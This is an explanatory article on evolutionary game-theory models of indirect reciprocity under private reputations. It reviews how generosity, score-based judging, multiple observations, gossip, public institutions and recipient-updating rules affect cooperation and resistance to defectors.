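Suppose everyone considers Dan, a defector, bad, until Cara privately forgives him. When Ann refuses to help Dan, Cara sees her refuse someone good and labels her bad, while everyone else approves of Ann. Each observer forgives at random and in private, so forgiveness has the same effect as another source of observer error.

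Action generosity avoids this because observers can see it. If Cara helps Dan, they don't have to guess that she has changed her mind. With 5% action generosity, L1 players considered each other bad 10.9% of the time, slightly less than without it. But Dan gets help that he doesn't return, and under the stricter norms Cara also loses reputation for helping someone others consider bad.

When strategies evolved, ALLD's long-run share in competition with L1 and ALLC was 65.8% without generosity, 67.0% with action generosity and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Of the eight norms, only L7 benefited from generosity. Action generosity raised its share from 24.3% to 27.4%. L7's cooperation rate was highest when players forgave about 8% of the time, but even then defection remained the most common outcome.

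Forgiveness works better with Scoring, because helping always earns a good label under that norm. Generous Scoring, whose followers sometimes help bad recipients, is the exception in Murase and Hilbe's proof. At the right level of generosity, donors gain exactly as much from helping as they give up. All strategies then do equally well, so selection doesn't remove the norm, but it also doesn't stop others from gradually replacing it.

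### Scores instead of labels

Another option is to let one bad action count for less. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced each good or bad label with a private score from −5 to +5. An observer adds a point for each action that is good under the norm and subtracts one for each that is bad. Anyone with a score of zero or more counts as good. A donor at +5 therefore keeps a good reputation through five bad judgements in a row.

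They repeated the contest with ALLC and ALLD under the conditions that Hilbe and colleagues had used. L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population over the long run, whereas only L2 had done so with binary labels. Cooperation under these three norms stayed at around 85% even when observers misread 10% of actions. L8, which had led to no cooperation with binary labels, now led to cooperation more than half the time at that error rate.

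Scores also shorten recovery from a single disagreement. With scores, recovery time is proportional to the population size for all eight norms, including L2, L5, L6 and L8, which need about 1.3 interactions per player on average.

Scores made little difference to L3 to L6, because these norms still count it as good when one bad player refuses to help another. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a requirement to those that define the leading eight. When assessment is private and noisy, a norm must not count this refusal as good, a condition that only L1, L2, L7 and L8 meet.

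Cooperation under the four successful norms was highest with an intermediate number of levels. A wide scale protects good players from mistakes, but it also makes defectors who start with a good score slower to identify. L2's share of the population at first fell as levels were added, from 89% with two levels to 46% with three.

The scores don't give these norms a clear advantage over ALLC, which spreads among their followers about as easily as a neutral mutation would. Defectors can still invade once ALLC has spread. Cooperation rates are high mainly because L1, L2 and L7 return much more easily after defectors have taken over.

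### Judging on more than one action

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, kept binary labels but let observers look at several actions before assigning one. An observer picks M of the donor's recent interactions at random, judges each by the norm, and labels the donor good if at least m of the M actions pass. The simplest version that tolerates a bad action, which they call "look twice, forgive once", has M = 2 and m = 1.

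With b/c = 5, 2% execution errors and a 2% chance of misjudging each action, a population using this rule resists both ALLC and ALLD under Scoring, Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning, with a cooperation rate above 99.8% in each case. The rate is calculated from reputations, so it counts intended help. With 2% of attempts failing, recipients would get help about 98% of the time.

The rule works because an observer condemns a donor only if both actions look bad. Suppose again that everyone is a discriminator using Stern Judging and there are no errors. If a share x of opinions is bad, one action looks bad with probability 2x(1 − x), so two independent actions both look bad with probability [2x(1 − x)]², which is always smaller than x. If half of all opinions are bad at the start, the share falls to 25%, 14%, 6% and 1% over the next four rounds. If observers judged donors on only one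 action, it would stay at 50%.

The strict version, which requires both actions to look good, does worse than a single observation under every norm. Without errors, a small share of bad opinions roughly quadruples each round under this rule, because either of two disagreements is enough to condemn the donor.

Observers who take a second look also forgive more selectively than those who are generous at random. At the 2% error rates, if a discriminator's first action looks bad, the second has about a 96% chance of looking good. For a rare ALLD player, the chance is about 2%. Assessment generosity of 5% would clear either player 5% of the time. Observers who look twice still draw different samples of the same person's behaviour, but most samples from a discriminator lead to the same label.

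A few players who look twice cannot invade a population of defectors, because under Stern Judging many defectors look good to them when nearly everyone defects. A population of players who look twice can also lose ground to players who help at random with a high probability, between about 80% and 100% under Scoring. A mixture of tolerant and strict observers resisted such players at every probability that Michel-Mata and colleagues tested. This is consistent with Murase and Hilbe's proof, which doesn't rule out stable mixtures of several strategies.

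The rule also depends on observers being able to see several of each donor's actions. Michel-Mata and colleagues assume that this information is free, partly with social media in mind. But players usually evolved to look as few times as they could while still looking more than once. Those who look more often tend to consider more people good, so rivals who look less often can refuse to help a few more times and still be considered good.

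Judging others on two actions sustained cooperation even when some players used Scoring and others Stern Judging. Both norms approve of helping a good recipient and condemn refusing to help one, and observing a second action can often settle the remaining disagreements. When all players judged on two actions, the cooperation rate was above 97.5%, including when the two norms coexisted permanently.

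## Bringing opinions into agreement through gossip, institutions and observed treatment

Most of the remedies so far change how Cara judges Ann when they disagree about Ben. Another approach is to remove the disagreement, which people can do by passing on opinions, relying on a common authority, or noticing how others treat someone.

Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, argue that all the main remedies for private disagreement work by synchronising opinions, and so recover the public information that older models assumed. This describes gossip and institutions well, but empathetic evaluation less well, because empathetic observers can keep disagreeing about Ben without harm to Ann. It doesn't describe random private forgiveness, which Schmid and colleagues found creates new disagreements.

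People can also agree on an opinion that is wrong. As with public assessment, a shared mistake about Ben doesn't stop the others from cooperating, but Ben loses help he has earned.

### How much agreement is enough

Murase and Hilbe worked out how much agreement a norm needs when opinions are neither independent nor identical. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, Ann considers Ben good, and each observer also considers him good with probability h_G. Under Stern Judging, helping Ben raises Ann's chance of a good label by 1 − 2e₂ if the observer agrees with her about Ben, and lowers it by the same amount if the observer disagrees. Since a good label is worth b, Ann should help only if

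(2h_G − 1)(1 − 2e₂)b > c.

When b is five times c and the labelling error rate e₂ is 2%, h_G must be above about 60%. Watching the same interactions doesn't raise h_G that far. Under Stern Judging, it settles at 50% even when everyone sees every interaction, and at 50% no benefit is large enough.

Under Simple Standing, h_G is about 98% when everyone watches, so Ann benefits from helping people she considers good. Let h_B be the chance that an observer considers Ben good when Ann considers him bad. Helping Ben can improve Ann's reputation only with observers who consider him good, so she should refuse if h_B(1 − 2e₂)b < c. When errors are rare, h_B is about one half, because about half of all bad opinions are one person's mistake about someone whom nearly everyone else considers good. Ann therefore does better to help everyone once b exceeds about 2c. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the same limit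 by comparing the norm's followers with ALLC. More agreement lowers h_B, which raises the limit.

### Two forms of gossip

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) examines how much gossip it takes to produce enough agreement. In the model, each person first privately judges every donor on one randomly chosen interaction. People then gossip for a period, and the two steps repeat until reputations settle.

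In the first form of gossip, everyone picks a random peer in each round and adopts that peer's opinion of Ben. They do the same for every other member of the population. Two people are sure to agree about Ben if their opinions trace back to the same person. In a population of N, each round adds a 1/N chance that they share a source. After T rounds, disagreement has fallen to e^(−τ) times its original level, where τ = T/N is the duration of gossip.

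In the second form, one randomly chosen person is the source for everyone. Each of the others adopts the source's opinion of Ben with probability s and otherwise keeps their own. Two people both adopt it with probability s², and then they agree. Otherwise, they are as likely to disagree as before, so disagreement falls to 1 − s² times its original level.

The two forms have the same effect on reputations when e^(−τ) = 1 − s². In the equations of the previous section, s² also replaces E, the probability of empathetic evaluation. Gossip can therefore help Stern Judging as much as empathy can, without anyone having to work out what a donor was thinking.

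The two forms of gossip require very different amounts of communication. In a population of 100, peer gossip of duration 1 means that everyone replaces each opinion 100 times between private judgements. Consulting a single source about 80% of the time produces the same level of agreement. The number of rounds of peer gossip needed grows in proportion to the population, and in an infinite population no finite number would have any effect. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions in large groups may limit the size of group in which indirect reciprocity can work.

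### The minimum amount of gossip

For Stern Judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues derived two conditions under which a population of discriminators resists both ALLC and ALLD. The first is that b/c exceeds m = 1/[(1 − 2e₂)(1 − e₁)], where e₁ is the probability that intended help fails. This condition also applies under public assessment. The second is that gossip lasts longer than τ*, where, writing x for b/c and k for 1/[2(1 − e₂)],

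τ* = ln{[(x − 2k)/(x − k)] × [x/(x − m)]}.

If b is five times c and both error rates are 2%, τ* is about 0.12. This corresponds to 12 rounds of peer gossip among 100 people, or a one-in-three chance of consulting the single source. The table uses the same equations and error rates.

| Duration of gossip (τ) | Matching chance of consulting the source | Good opinions of discriminators | b/c needed to keep ALLD out |
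|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | no value is enough |
| 0.12 | 34% | 56% | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | 57% | 70% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.15 |
| unlimited | 100% | 96% | 1.06 |

The minimum amount of gossip is enough to keep defectors out but not to make people very cooperative. At τ = 0.12, discriminators still consider each other bad 44% of the time. Some gossip is always necessary, however large the benefit of being helped, and more is needed when errors in helping or labelling are more frequent.

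Murase and Hilbe obtained the same threshold from h and h_G in a version of the model where intended help never fails. They also showed that, above this threshold, discriminators resist mutants with any other action rule, including those who help at random. Their analysis doesn't cover mutants who judge others differently, and they note that a mutant whose assessment rule produces more agreement might invade.

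### When gossip is wrong

Gossip spreads false opinions as readily as true ones. Suppose 2% of people wrongly consider Ben bad. If everyone gossips for long enough without mishearing each other, they will all end up with the same opinion of him, and there is a 2% chance that it will be the wrong one.

A period of gossip therefore leaves the average share of good opinions unchanged. The share rises afterwards, with each new round of judgement, because observers approve of discriminators more often when they agree with the opinions the discriminators act on. Gossip doesn't help ALLC and ALLD players in this way, because their actions don't depend on their opinions.

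Kawakatsu and colleagues then let people mishear or misreport what they were told. If good reports turn bad as often as bad reports turn good, these errors create new disagreement, so the population needs more gossip to keep defectors out. Even unlimited gossip then supports less cooperation than public assessment would.

Errors that mostly go in one direction can have the opposite effect. Turning bad reports into good ones reduces the amount of gossip needed under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning. Under Stern Judging, if people often mishear each other, a slight bias towards turning good reports into bad ones makes cooperation harder to stabilise, but a strong one makes it easier. With a strong enough bias in either direction, the population can need less gossip than if nobody misheard. People come to agree more quickly when nearly all the errors go the same way, even though many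 of their shared opinions are false. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, turning good reports into bad ones only makes it harder to keep out ALLD.

Accuracy matters more in a different model of gossip, from Michele Gelfand's team, in which cooperation thrived only when gossip was accurate (Stanford University, 2024). Gossip in that model deters selfish behaviour because people worry about what others will hear. They would have less reason to behave well if the gossip didn't depend on how they behaved.

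In Gelfand's model, agents follow one of six strategies for exchanging gossip, while Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that everyone gossips equally often and with the same bias. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that in some earlier models, dishonest gossipers did better than honest ones, although dishonesty tended to undermine cooperation. They leave open what happens if several sources contradict each other, or if people gossip mainly within their own group. The population might then split into camps that each agree internally.

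### One verdict from several observers

An institution can replace many rounds of gossip with one announcement. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models an institution as a small group of observers. Each member judges a donor separately, and the institution then broadcasts a single label that its followers adopt. A strict institution labels the donor good only if all members consider the donor good, while a tolerant one requires only one favourable opinion.

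If each member approves of a donor with probability p, a strict institution with two members approves with probability p², and a tolerant one with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The table shows how this affects reputations in a population of discriminators who all follow the institution. Both error rates are 2%, and the figures in brackets are for a rare ALLD player.

| Norm | One member | Two members, strict | Two members, tolerant |
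|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging or Simple Standing | 96% good (6%) | 93% good (1%) | 99.8% good (4%) |
| Scoring or Shunning | 34% good (2%) | 0% good (0%) | 99.8% good (4%) |

Under Scoring and Shunning, one refusal leads to another, and a strict institution makes this much worse because a single refusal to help a bad recipient ruins the donor's reputation. A tolerant institution stops the chain of refusals if one of its members has seen the donor help someone good. This is the "look twice, forgive once" rule of Michel-Mata and colleagues, except that the whole population shares the result.

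Stern Judging and Simple Standing don't have this problem, so under these norms a strict institution can be hard on defectors without badly harming everyone else. It keeps defectors out better than a single observer does, but it also gives 7% of discriminators a bad public label, compared with 4% under a single observer, even though discriminators follow the norm. Some of them tried to help and failed, while others were labelled bad by mistake.

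Radzvilavicius and colleagues let ALLC, ALLD and discriminators compete in simulated populations of 50, with b five times c. As the table suggests, strict institutions produced the most cooperation under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, while tolerant institutions did so under Scoring and Shunning. Every norm could sustain high cooperation with the right institution. The best institution always had more than one member, but two were usually enough.

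### Why people would follow an institution

These results assume that everyone accepts the broadcast. To test whether they would, Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced one follower of an institution into a population of discriminators who relied on private judgement. They then measured how often the whole population came to follow the institution.

Under egocentric Stern Judging, about half of all private opinions are good. If two institution members judge independently, a strict broadcast at first labels about a quarter of the population good, while a tolerant one labels about three quarters good. The first person to follow the strict institution therefore helps fewer people than others do. About half the population still considers the follower good, the same share as for anyone else, so the follower receives as much help as others while giving less. Following a strict institution can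 therefore spread, but followers' opinions begin to match and cooperation increases only when more people follow it.

The first follower of a tolerant institution helps more people but gets no better reputation in return. Selection opposes following such an institution when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 5, but favours it when b/c is above about 50.

Under Scoring, by contrast, following a tolerant institution spreads more easily than following a strict one. Few people have good reputations to begin with, so a strict institution labels nearly everyone bad. Its first follower refuses to help almost everyone and gets a bad reputation for it. If the institution is tolerant and has at least two members, following it can spread, because the follower helps more people and observers approve of that.

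Empathetic populations usually have less to gain from an institution, since they already cooperate well. But under Shunning, for example, the practice of following a tolerant institution spreads more readily when private observers are empathetic.

Once everyone follows an institution that suits their norm, a person who returns to private judgement usually does worse, because they will sometimes consider a publicly good recipient bad, refuse to help, and get a bad public label. This discourages dissent even when the dissenter is right. Suppose the institution has wrongly labelled Ben bad and Ann knows it. If she helps him under Stern Judging, the institution's members will consider her bad too.

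### Taxes, audits and bribes

An institution's observers have to be paid, and Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, calculated how much people would be willing to contribute. With Stern Judging and a single observer, discriminators earn (b − c)(1 − e₂) on average over one turn in each role. Without the institution, defectors take over and everyone earns nothing, so people would rationally pay up to that full amount. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% labelling errors (e₂ = 0.02), the maximum is 3.92.

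A person would earn more by using the institution without paying for it. To prevent this, the institution can audit people at random and publicly label anyone who hasn't paid as bad. Others then refuse to help that person, and refusing costs them nothing. Discriminators who avoid the tax cannot spread if the chance of an audit in each round is greater than the tax divided by the maximum tax. If the institution charges half the maximum, for example, it needs to audit people more than half the time.

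Kessinger and Plotkin also show how defectors benefit from mistakes that the whole population shares. A rare defector has a good label with probability 2e₂(1 − e₂), or about 4% if the observer mislabels people 2% of the time (e₂ = 0.02). Half of this comes from errors in labelling the defector, and half from the defector refusing to help discriminators whom the institution has wrongly labelled bad, which counts as good behaviour under Stern Judging.

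Cooperation can survive occasional errors of this kind, but not the steady sale of false labels. If institution members accept bribes, defectors can buy good reputations, and everyone will agree that they deserve help. Kessinger and Plotkin found that auditing the members often enough can prevent bribery from spreading.

### Learning from how others treat someone

Gossip and institutions both require people to share information beyond what they see. *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler possibility, in which an observer who sees Ann help Ben can update their opinion of both people. In most models, the observer updates only their opinion of Ann.

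One particularly effective rule was recipient image scoring, under which an observer considers the recipient good if the donor helps and bad if the donor refuses. Suppose Cara considers Ben bad while everyone else considers him good. If she sees Ann help him, she changes her mind, and the disagreement ends before it can affect her judgement of the next person who helps him. If Ann refuses, everyone watching comes to consider Ben bad. Either way, those who see the interaction correctly end up with the same opinion of him.

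The rule works rather like gossip. A discriminator's action reveals their opinion of the recipient, so anyone who sees the action can copy that opinion without a conversation. The observer doesn't need to know whether the opinion is right or what the discriminator was thinking.

Tham and colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and led to high cooperation, and Kobe University reports that all 61 included some way of updating the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. Murase and Hilbe's proof that cooperative norms are unstable also covers norms that update the recipient's reputation, but it applies only when opinions are independent. The 61 norms must therefore owe their stability partly to the agreement they create.

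But observers can also base their opinion of a recipient on a donor who refuses without good reason. If a defector refuses to help Ben, observers using recipient image scoring will consider Ben bad even though he has done nothing. Discriminators among them may then refuse to help him too, giving anyone who sees those refusals another reason to consider him bad. The observers then agree about Ben because they have all adopted the same mistaken opinion from someone else's refusal.

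Tham warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion or bullying, if we treat someone badly simply because we see others doing so. Tham leaves it to future experiments to test whether people actually form reputations this way.
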